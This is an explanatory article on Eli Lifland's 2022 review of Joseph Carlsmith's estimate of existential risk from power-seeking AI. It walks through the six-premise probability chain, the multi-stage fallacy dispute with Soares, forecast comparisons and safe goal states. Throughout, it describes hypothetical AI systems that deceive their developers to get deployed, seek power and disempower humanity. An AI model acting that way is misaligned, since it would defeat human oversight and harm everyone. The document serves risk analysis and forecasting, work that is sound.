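# Eli Lifland's 2022 Review of Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"

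## Carlsmith's 2021 estimate and the dispute over multiplying probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. The forecaster Eli Lifland reviewed the report in September 2022 and, using the same six premises, estimated 30%. He guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe through AI by any route was roughly 35 to 40%. He also argued that the report's framing biases estimates downward.

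Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically and permanently reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Extinction is one kind. Carlsmith focuses on loss of control, in which people build AI systems that plan and strategise better than humans do, the systems turn out to have the wrong objectives, and they take power because power is useful for almost any objective. He compares this with a nuclear accident, but notes that a power-seeking agent would actively resist being contained, unlike contamination, which is only hard to clean up. He chose 2070 as the cut-off for his estimate because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right.

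### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents fairly accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A chess engine plans and can beat any human player, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game.

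An APS system engages in misaligned power-seeking when it gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" if it never does this on the inputs it actually receives, and PS-misaligned if it does. Practical PS-alignment requires less than good behaviour in every conceivable situation, which matters for his third premise.

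The table lists the premises in plain words, with Carlsmith's credence in each. Every credence after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The last column gives the running product of the credences.

| Premise | In plain words | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
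| Alignment difficulty | Practically PS-aligned systems will be much harder to build than PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems will seek power in misaligned ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

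Carlsmith argues for some of these figures at length and for others hardly at all. His 65% for Timelines relies on other work at Open Philanthropy, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. He gives Incentives 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many jobs. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead.

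He had the most trouble estimating the difficulty of alignment. He thinks a fully aligned APS system would be very hard to build with anything like current machine learning, where developers select systems for measured behaviour and neither directly control nor understand their objectives. But practical alignment is a lower standard, and strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might do much to achieve it. He also wonders how often a dangerous system would look worth deploying, since it would have to deceive its developers, or people would have to misjudge the danger or knowingly run the risk. He settled on a probability of 40%.

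For High-impact failures, Carlsmith weighs the possibility of warning shots, harmful but recoverable failures that might prompt people to correct course, against the number of careless actors in the world. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, so he thinks failures on that scale are still far from Disempowerment, although he writes that by then "things are looking dire". He says he has not thought very much about his 95% for Catastrophe.

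Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives just over 0.05, or 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He holds the result loosely. When he used low-end and high-end figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall figure to above 10%. The note gives no new credences for the separate premises, so it doesn't show which of them he had come to think more likely.

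### What Carlsmith concedes about the method

Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, but people may not be able to supply the right numbers. Carlsmith lists three ways the exercise may mislead. People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so underestimate how closely the later ones are connected to them. They may avoid very high probabilities, in which case each extra premise lowers the product regardless of its content. The conclusion can also be true even when one of the premises is false.

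Carlsmith accepts that the last of these applies to his own estimate, which makes it a lower bound. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident, and a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Still, if he learned that one of his premises was false, he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century. He also has reasons to suspect that his estimate may be too high. The scenario seems to him a very specific way for the future to go, and forecasts of that kind usually fail. Most of the people he discusses it with already worry about AI.

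The suspected error in multiplying long chains of probabilities is called the multi-stage fallacy. The usual example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six hurdles and assigning 50% to each. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that once Trump had cleared four hurdles, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who clears four hurdles is probably stronger than Silver had supposed, so Silver should have given the later hurdles higher probabilities. Yudkowsky added that people update far less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one happen. He also thought that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, which lowers the final estimate.

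Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, would work. Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional all along. He granted that it is very hard to imagine being in a world where several unlikely things have already happened, and called this a real downside of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously. But he added that businesses estimate what share of visitors will end up buying by multiplying through the steps, and that in his experience they do much better that way than by guessing the total. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post passed on a recollection that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method constantly. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal, but it suggests that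 "fallacy" is too strong a word for a method that works when the inputs are good, and that the argument should be about the inputs.

Carlsmith's own remedy was an appendix that recasts the argument. A shorter version keeps Timelines at 65%, puts Alignment difficulty at 35%, and merges all later premises into one at 20%, for a total of 4.6%. Alignment difficulty drops from 40% because this version no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer misaligned systems would look attractive to deploy. The shorter version should give a higher total than the six-premise version's 5.1%, since it also covers catastrophes in which the Incentives premise is false. The difference is well within the rounding, but it shows how little can be concluded from the comparison. Carlsmith had set out to make his figures agree across versions, and he doubted that the exercise did much against bias because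 he had got used to thinking in six steps.

The appendix also has versions in positive form, which ask how likely it is that things go well. The version with three premises gives a 35% chance that APS systems prove infeasible. If they are feasible, it gives a 65% chance that alignment turns out not to be so much harder. If alignment is that much harder, it gives an 80% chance that the misaligned systems do not cause a catastrophe. Any one of these outcomes is enough to avoid catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding it is 1 − 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 95%.

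### The reviews and Soares's objection

Open Philanthropy sought outside reviews of the draft and gave reviewers a standard form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The form asks whether each section of the report is persuasive and requests a rough probability for each premise, given the ones before it. The short names in the table above come from this form. Its instructions request only a loose sense of where the reviewer stands and explain that even rough numbers are better than words like "plausible". Carlsmith's six figures appear near the end, just before a question about the reviewer's own overall probability. The form gives his low-end estimate as 0.1%, not 1%. Placing his figures late does little to prevent anchoring, because the form also tells reviewers to read the report first.

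On 16 December 2021 Carlsmith published the reviews he had permission to share, along with some replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Lifland's review was added in October 2022. The most sustained attack on Carlsmith's method came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk non-profit co-founded by Yudkowsky. In *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, Soares (2021) wrote free-form comments instead of following the questionnaire. He thought the report was clear and well reasoned, but that its estimate was much too low.

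Soares feared that the format of Carlsmith's argument had produced most of his 5% estimate. If someone breaks a claim into *n* steps and, wanting to seem reasonably uncertain, gives each step about even odds, the product will be about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the claim is. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. This coincidence is suggestive, but it isn't enough to show that the format produced the estimate, because Carlsmith's six figures run from 40% to 95%, their product is more than three times 1 in 64, and he gives reasons for nearly all of them.

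Soares's argument is stronger when it concerns the later steps in a chain. If several surprising steps on the list have already happened, some underlying force is probably driving them all, and it will make the remaining steps more likely too. Whoever wrote the list in advance also evidently understood something about the subject, which should reduce a forecaster's doubts about the rest of it. The later conditional probabilities should therefore become so high that splitting the remainder into more steps would no longer lower the total. Carlsmith's figures do not follow this pattern. He assigns 65% to High-impact failures and then 40% to Disempowerment, although the second figure assumes that APS systems exist, alignment has proved hard, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

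Soares also had a concrete reason for a higher number on that step. He thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so AI development might pass through that gap very quickly. He also did not expect governments to make use of a warning if they got one. He called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and bet that it would not even end gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that he felt the force of the first point and had been thinking of revising the Disempowerment premise to reflect a closer link with the one before. Replacing his 40% for that step with Soares's 95%, while keeping his other five credences, raises the product from 5% to about 12%.

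Soares also tried the method on himself. In the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that the six-premise version would come out lower, filled it in quickly with 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and got about 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either, and put his real probability above both figures. This check gives him only limited support, because doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, while he and Carlsmith differ by more than seventy. Even in the three-premise version, which hardly anyone would say has too many steps, Soares gives 95% where Carlsmith gives 35% on alignment difficulty, and 95% where Carlsmith gives 20% on the final premise. Most of that gap looks like plain disagreement about AI and about how competently people will handle it.

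The positive versions in the appendix did not reassure Soares, who thought they had the same bias as the original. Survival in them requires only that one link of the catastrophe fail, so moderate uncertainty about each link pushes the estimated chance of survival towards 63 in 64 for six links, or 7 in 8 for three. He wanted Carlsmith to write survival as a conjunction too. For example, survival might require at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that approaches the problem seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not hold those numbers; he offered them to show how much the answer depends on which outcome is written as a conjunction.

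### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith answered point by point, and Soares published the replies alongside his own text. Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims really are conjunctive, such as the prediction that next New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Anyone should break that prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities, but a general rule against many stages would forbid this. He allowed that if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to take the person who made the prediction very seriously, which illustrates Soares's point about late steps. Carlsmith thinks the skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides. If one factor drives several premises, it should be a separate premise. Silver, for example, could have asked directly how likely it was that Trump was a really effective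 campaigner.

By that standard, he thought the case about AI needed roughly three premises at minimum. The systems have to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. A reasonable person can be unsure of each for different reasons. He named a few common causes that might link the premises, including a very fast take-off in AI capabilities and general civilisational incompetence. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon APS systems arrive.

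He replied that the conjunctive account of survival depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions, and it plainly might not. People could survive with less than twenty years' notice, or a middling research community could solve an easy version of the problem. This is a good answer, though neither of them noted that it makes the 22.5% a lower bound on survival, for the same reason that Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound on catastrophe. Both bounds can be correct, since together they leave more than 70% of the probability unallocated.

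Soares agrees that some arguments are conjunctive and some disjunctive, but he considers the argument for survival conjunctive. He thinks a forecaster who treats it otherwise will overestimate the odds of survival unless they are unusually good at pushing conditional probabilities to extremes, a skill he does not see in the report. He offers no way to tell whether an extreme probability late in the chain is justified or overconfident. Carlsmith has no test for whether an argument has been divided in the right places beyond what he calls "discriminating taste", and he does not explain in his reply why his credences fall near the end of the chain.

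Estimates from people who both multiplied and guessed directly would help settle the dispute more than the arguments on either side. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, gave six answers whose product was 0.4%. In a comment under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that this had surprised him, since at the time he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that the long chain of probabilities had pulled the figure down. It remains unclear which number was better, and the form he filled in had no question comparing them. Forecasters first got that question in a 2023 version of the survey.

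## Lifland's six probabilities of September 2022

On 30 September 2022, Lifland posted two excerpts from his review, with links to the full text in a Google Doc. They appeared on the discussion site LessWrong and on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy had asked for reviews the year before, but Lifland seems to have written his on his own initiative. He was testing whether he was suited to thinking about AI risk full time, and his fellow forecaster Misha Yagudin suggested that they work through Carlsmith's report together. They spent at least two months on the report and the earlier reviews, meeting several times a week. Lifland later told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, that reviewing other people's work had been the most useful and tractable way to get started.

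Yagudin, Lifland and Nuño Sempere had also started Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting team that recruits mostly people with strong records on public prediction platforms. The group discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over a few weekly meetings. Lifland expected a lot of scepticism, but almost all the forecasters gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. He cross-posted the group's AI forecasts to his blog, Foxy Scout, but doesn't seem to have cross-posted his review of Carlsmith there.

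### Where the sixfold gap comes from

Lifland kept Carlsmith's figures for the first and last premises and raised the four in between. The last column of the table gives the total Carlsmith would have reached if he had adopted Lifland's figure for that row's premise alone.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Ratio | Carlsmith's total with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 1.0 | 5.1% |
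| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 1.9 | 9.6% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 1.4 | 7.1% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 2.0 | 10.3% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.0 | 5.1% |
| Product | 5.1% | 30% | 5.8 | |

Disempowerment and Alignment difficulty account for most of the gap. If Carlsmith had adopted Lifland's figures for both, his total would be 19%. None of the gap comes from Timelines, on which they agree. If APS systems are feasible by 2070, the risk is about 46% by Lifland's figures and 8% by Carlsmith's.

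The ratios make the disagreement over High-impact failures look smaller than it is. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that misaligned systems would never do a trillion dollars of damage, even with strong incentives to build them and a hard alignment problem. Lifland reduced this chance to 10%, a factor of 3.5, which is more than he reduced it at any other step. The change has little effect on the product because Carlsmith's probability of failure was already fairly high, at 65%.

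In the excerpts, Lifland gives a general reason for going higher than Carlsmith rather than defending each of the six figures. He argues that safety requires a state in which no actor deploys a system that disempowers humanity. This reason applies most obviously to High-impact failures and Disempowerment. It has less to do with the technical difficulty of alignment, where Lifland's figure is nearly double Carlsmith's.

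The sixfold gap is also measured against Carlsmith's 2021 estimate. By the time the review appeared, he had raised that estimate to above 10%, which narrowed the gap to less than threefold.

### The 35 to 40% and the missing routes

Lifland's figure for AI catastrophes by any route adds five to ten percentage points to his 30%. The added points must cover misaligned systems that take power without satisfying every premise, people who deliberately misuse AI, and anything else. He didn't say how he would divide them, and he didn't repeat the 2070 deadline in the question he was answering. In a footnote to the Samotsvety forecasts three weeks earlier, he had called catastrophes other than misaligned takeover a non-negligible consideration for him, though he gave takeover most of the weight. Carlsmith's allowance of a point or two for missing routes is about as large relative to his overall estimate,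 but it covers only power-seeking.

Lifland's example of a missing route is a developer deploying a system that is not even superficially attractive to deploy, which the Alignment difficulty premise leaves out. If aligned systems are only slightly harder to build, the premise is false and the six-step product includes no risk from that scenario, though a reckless developer could still cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith had already conceded something similar about accidental deployment, but neither he nor Lifland has estimated the probability of this route.

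Lifland also wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness. Carlsmith's definition depends on how accurately a system models power over people, and accuracy comes in degrees. A language model that can write a competent essay on military coups might or might not qualify, depending on whether the definition also requires it to use that knowledge when it plans. Two people who both give Timelines 65% may therefore be forecasting different things. A low bar makes Timelines easier to satisfy but includes systems that are less able to take over, which should lower the later probabilities.

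### Other forecasts from the same month

Samotsvety published its AI forecasts on 9 September 2022. Eleven members answered five questions. For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Because concern about AI is common among effective altruists, he also calculated separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety.

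| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

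Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here meant AI that transforms the world about as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would.

Lifland had recently given 35% for takeover by 2100 in a review of philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. That fits with his 30% on the six premises, because the takeover question allows thirty more years, does not require all six premises and sets aside other catastrophes that might come first. He was more worried than his group. Its most comparable estimate to his 46% was 38% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070, even though its question was broader, counting any existential catastrophe caused by AI and setting no deadline.

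The five less engaged members saw much less risk than the whole group, although they thought AGI by 2100 slightly more likely. They must therefore have been more optimistic about what happens once AGI exists. The sample is small, because dropping two of the five forecasts leaves three. The full aggregate is not an independent check on Lifland either, because he was a member of the group and most of the others had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report. Lifland said he would give more weight to individuals with good judgement who had thought about AI risk at length. He named Carlsmith as one of them, but three weeks later he published a figure six times Carlsmith's.

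On 15 September, Lifland (posting as elifland, 2022) estimated in *Forecasting thread* that the chance of existential catastrophe from AI was about 50%, with no deadline. He split the other 50% into 10% for alignment turning out not to be very hard and 40% for people solving it through hard technical work, with a great deal of help from governance and coordination in half of those cases. He thought timing mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", with the risk falling from 65% if AGI arrived before 2025 to 45% if it arrived after 2060.

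Multiplying his figures shows that AGI arriving by 2060 contributes 33 of the 50 percentage points. This is close to the 35 to 40% he gave two weeks later, if that figure covers the period to 2070. His 65% for Timelines is harder to reconcile with the post, in which he gave AGI a 62% chance of arriving by 2060. APS systems need to beat the best humans only at some important tasks, and they had ten more years to appear, so one would expect a figure well above 65%. The mismatch may come from differing definitions, since he didn't define AGI in the post, or he may have just kept Carlsmith's number.

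### Lifland's later estimates

After ChatGPT came out that November, Lifland said in a recorded conversation that he might now raise his probability of existential catastrophe from misalignment alone from 30% to 35 or 40%, the same as his earlier figure for AI catastrophes of every kind. He added that the final number often has little value, and that the report was useful mainly because other people could build on it.

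Most of his published forecasts since then concern dates. He went on to work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. In one of its two endings, companies keep racing, and misaligned systems take control and kill almost everyone by 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's median date for AGI was 2060 in 2021 and 2050 by July 2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on two standard AI tests. It was 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. By January 2026 it had moved later, to 2035, as the group corrected its forecasting model and then built a new one.

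In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland moved his median about a year and a half earlier because AI systems had improved at programming faster than he expected. The group shortened its forecasts slightly more in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August.

These forecasts are for AGI, which the group defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than the advanced capability in Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, so APS systems should come sooner. The August update moved closer to Carlsmith's Timelines premise by assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Timelines also concerns what is possible and affordable, whatever companies or governments choose to do.

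Lifland's dates are hard to reconcile with a 35% chance that APS systems are still infeasible in 2070. Before the April update, he told Filan that his 75th percentile for full automation of coding at a leading AI company was the late 2030s or perhaps 2040. Raising Timelines to 95% and keeping his other five figures from 2022 would give a product of 44%. That calculation is not his, and he may have changed his mind about the other premises too.

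The timelines posts give no probability of catastrophe. In the interview with Filan, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%. He thought that keeping people alive would require little from such an AI, and that it might care about them very slightly. This is consistent with his 95% for Catastrophe, because people could survive but still lose nearly all of humanity's future potential.

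### Timelines and Incentives in December 2026

Both premises now look more likely than Carlsmith or Lifland estimated. Customers are paying large sums for general models that plan and carry out long tasks, which weakens Carlsmith's main doubt about Incentives, that narrow systems might do the work instead. The AI Futures Project reported that Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. As for Timelines, Anthropic's employees estimated in an April survey that AI made their coding about four times as fast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead suspect that such surveys overestimate the speed-up. They also cite a study by the evaluation group METR that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR itself considered too low, and mention preliminary results in which Anthropic's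 Opus 5 model matched human experts at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. Little of this evidence bears directly on strategic awareness, the part of the definition that Lifland found unclear. Still, the remaining uncertainty about these two premises explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. With both set to 100%, the other four probabilities multiply to 10% for Carlsmith and 51% for Lifland, still a fivefold gap.

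## Lifland's argument that the report's framing lowers estimates

Lifland's main criticism is that Carlsmith's six premises describe only how a catastrophe could happen. He thinks forecasters should also ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and how likely they are to reach it. He expects readers who skip these questions to make estimates that are too low. He acknowledges that this criticism resembles Soares's objection to treating catastrophe as a conjunction, but he adds an argument about how many people will be able to deploy a dangerous system.

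### Win conditions

Lifland thinks people should often reason about the future of AI the way players reason about a strategy board game. Players often aim for a win condition, a position from which they can feel fairly confident of winning even though much of the game remains, such as having a set of cards that will keep earning points.

In Lifland's ultimate goal state, some number of aligned APS systems are filling the universe with value, and there is essentially no chance that anyone will create misaligned ones that disrupt this. He also suggests aiming for fairly stable intermediate states. In his example, the major developers agree to slow down AI scaling, aligned non-APS systems police the world for dangerous systems, and researchers use the aligned systems or whole brain emulations (computer copies of human brains) to do a great deal of alignment work. Lifland says a conversation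 with Carlsmith helped him with this point.

The policing matters because a slowdown among the major developers does not protect against a newcomer who ignores it. Someone who asks only whether a catastrophe happens may settle for a story in which people catch the first dangerous system and never consider the next one.

### The number of actors

Lifland accepts that Carlsmith's approach is technically fine. The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it must add up to 100%, so a perfectly consistent forecaster could start from either and reach the same estimate. But Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing encourages two mistakes in how people judge probabilities.

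Safety depends on whether any actor anywhere will deploy an APS system that disempowers humanity, but readers may instead picture a particular system, or a particular set of them, and ask how likely it is to do so. Lifland thinks it is very hard to account for all actors intuitively while working through the premises. Readers also avoid very high probabilities because these feel overconfident, as Carlsmith and Soares had both warned. Lifland adds that very high probabilities may be correct because it may be hard to reach a state in which new actors can no longer easily build misaligned APS systems.

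An invented example shows how much the number of actors could matter. Suppose 50 developers each deploy one system, and each deployment independently carries a 2% chance of disaster. A reader who pictures a single deployment will put the risk at 2%. But the chance that all 50 go well is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 64%, rising to about 98% with 200 deployments.

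These figures depend heavily on the deployments being independent. Developers will probably use similar methods, so their systems may be safe or unsafe for the same reasons. The table keeps the average risk at 2% per deployment and changes only the correlation between the 50 outcomes.

| How the outcomes are linked | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Independent | 64% |
| 10% chance that alignment is hard and every deployment carries a 20% risk; otherwise no risk | 10% |
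| All go well or all go badly together | 2% |

In the middle case, ten safe deployments in a row would be good evidence that alignment is easy, and the risk from the next one would fall from 2% to about 0.2%. A forecaster who multiplies 0.98 by itself fifty times ignores that evidence. This is the multi-stage fallacy again, but here the stages lead to survival, so the error makes the forecaster too pessimistic.

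However, correlation supports Carlsmith's low estimate less than the table suggests, because his later premises are conditional on alignment being hard. Under that condition, only the middle case's branch with a 20% risk per deployment remains, and at least one disaster in 50 deployments is almost certain. Developers' outcomes are correlated largely because they face the same technical problem, which the Alignment difficulty premise already accounts for.

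Correction after a first failure also changes the result. Suppose again that the 50 deployments are independent, that each has a 2% chance of a serious failure, and that a quarter of such failures are unrecoverable. If nobody learns from the recoverable failures, the chance of an unrecoverable one is 22%. If the first recoverable failure leads people to prevent all later failures, the chance is 16%. The benefit grows with the number of deployments. With 200, the chance is 63% without correction and just under 25% with it. With correction, it would stay below 25% however many deployments there were.

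But a perfect response would have to stop every later actor as well as the one that failed, so it would amount to one of Lifland's win conditions. A forecaster who expects correction to keep Disempowerment unlikely is therefore assuming that people will probably reach a stable state, and should be able to describe that state.

### Carlsmith's reply

Lifland posted a short exchange with Carlsmith along with his criticism. Carlsmith objected that the chance of reaching a nearly optimal future was too broad a question for his report, because he would have to estimate how likely people are to misuse aligned AI, how likely the future is to turn out mediocre without any obvious catastrophe, and how large the existential risks from other sources are. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which no actor will deploy APS systems that disempower humanity, and that the report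 could perhaps do more to stress the need to reach such a state.

Lifland agreed that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, and that his approach might make the project harder. But he argued that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them, and that a stable state doesn't have to be close to optimal. For example, a world that permanently banned APS systems and enforced the ban might be safe from them while giving up most of what they could have achieved.

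Carlsmith's objection arose partly because Lifland's original goal included fulfilling humanity's potential as well as avoiding catastrophe. When Lifland sets aside fulfilling humanity's potential, he and Carlsmith agree on most of the substance. Neither estimated how much a different framing would change the final number.

### What Carlsmith had already said about many actors

Carlsmith accounted for the number of actors. He worded High-impact failures to cover damage that misaligned systems do collectively, and Disempowerment to cover power-seeking that grows in aggregate. In the body of the report, he writes that a single decision to deploy may add little risk, but that small risks accumulate over time and across many actors. Uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe even if no single system was responsible.

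He also expects more and more actors to become able to build APS systems unless someone actively prevents it. Even if many are careful, some will probably be overconfident or willing to take larger risks for profit or power. Careless developers may also advance faster because they spend less on alignment, which pressures the others to be less careful.

Against this, Carlsmith gives examples of restraint. Drug companies compete to be first to market without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability hold them to a minimum standard. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents. As a counterexample, he cites climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem has continued to grow, partly because so many actors contribute.

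Carlsmith's reasons for his probabilities support Lifland's criticism at Disempowerment, the step where Lifland doubled Carlsmith's figure. For High-impact failures, Carlsmith mentions the many actors and their varying degrees of caution. For Disempowerment, where his figure drops to 40%, he says that the world might get its act together after a trillion dollars of damage, but he doesn't mention how many actors it would have to restrain, or for how long. Earlier in the report, he had written that people would need to correct the problem and also prevent it from recurring, and he had named the number of actors among its causes. He may well have had this in mind when he chose 40%, but a reader with only the premise and its short explanation could easily miss it.

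### Where the goal-state framing can mislead

Carlsmith's deadline complicates the comparison between the two framings. He estimates the risk up to 2070, and the world could reach that year without either a catastrophe or a win condition. The most obvious case is that nobody can build APS systems by then, which he and Lifland both consider 35% likely. The positive versions of Carlsmith's argument count this as avoiding catastrophe, while in Lifland's terms the outcome is still undecided. The chance of not reaching a win condition by 2070 is therefore an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe by that date, and a forecaster who treats the two as equal will overestimate the risk.

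Lifland returned to his argument in October 2022, in a LessWrong discussion of Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which listed gaps she saw in the usual argument about superhuman AI. One commenter suggested going through the scenarios in which each gap matters and collecting the obstacles. The commenter, who put the probability of existential catastrophe at 80%, thought the resulting list might push a reader towards seeing catastrophe as overwhelmingly likely. Lifland replied that he agreed "directionally" and quoted the central sentence of his review. Their shared point is sound, since a gap in the argument for catastrophe makes the conclusion less certain without showing that the world would be safe.

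Listing obstacles can also bias a forecast, because every added requirement lowers the estimated chance of survival, and some may be unnecessary, as Carlsmith had told Soares. Lifland's intermediate state has three parts, and giving each a 50% chance would put the whole at 12.5%. But he offered it as only one possible example. If there were three such states, each with an independent 12.5% chance, the chance of reaching at least one would be 33%. These hypothetical numbers illustrate why a forecaster who considers only one route to safety will be too pessimistic. Considering only one route to catastrophe makes a forecaster too optimistic for the same reason.

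Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing has some advantages but is probably less useful overall than the alternative, and he asks forecasters to at least make estimates under both framings and reconcile them. They could do this by dividing the possibilities in 2070 into catastrophe, stable safety and neither. Someone who gave 5% to catastrophe and 10% to stable safety would then have to explain why they saw an 85% chance that the world would still be in danger without having suffered a catastrophe.

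### Later work on intermediate safe states

Lifland wrote that he or his forecasting team, Samotsvety, might publish forecasts using more of a win-state framing within a few months. They don't seem to have done so. The posts that Samotsvety lists after September 2022 include updates on nuclear risk and AGI timelines. In October 2024, seven members forecast disasters rather than win states, estimating the chances that various catastrophes would kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. Lifland's LessWrong posts up to May 2025, published under the name elifland, deal mostly with timelines, scenarios and AI capabilities, and include no win-state forecast.

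BlueDot Impact's *Goal*, a set of notes on AI governance, uses the word "endgame" for a safe state in which AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or just long enough for people to plan what comes next. According to the notes, aiming for an endgame can make strategy clearer and more coherent than trying to avoid certain outcomes. But a framing could improve people's plans without making their probability estimates more accurate.

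*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues numerically that such a state has to last. A constant 1% risk of existential catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century, so a good strategy should keep reducing the risk. If the risk began at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. One reader objected that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were so low that failures were expected millions of years apart.

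Carlsmith (2025) has since written about goal states and the steps towards them in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, where he distinguishes two acceptable outcomes. In "victory", people avoid losing control of AI and gain the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", they keep control but give up some of those benefits, which fits Lifland's point that a stable state need not be optimal. To reach either outcome, developers must not build systems more powerful than they can handle safely. Carlsmith thinks this depends on progress in safety, accurate evaluation of risk and the ability to hold back when necessary. He adds that one cautious developer is not enough, and that competitive pressures get worse as the number of actors increases.

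Carlsmith calls the intermediate milestones "waystations", such as a global pause in frontier AI development, whole brain emulation, and AI systems that can safely carry out alignment research. People who reach one still need a path to an acceptable outcome, but a good waystation makes it clear why the rest of the path is much easier. He also warns that trying to guarantee safety under even the worst technical conditions could lead people towards highly coercive and centralised global governance. Later in the same series, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he says that the path he has outlined emphasises using AI for safety work, particularly automated alignment research.

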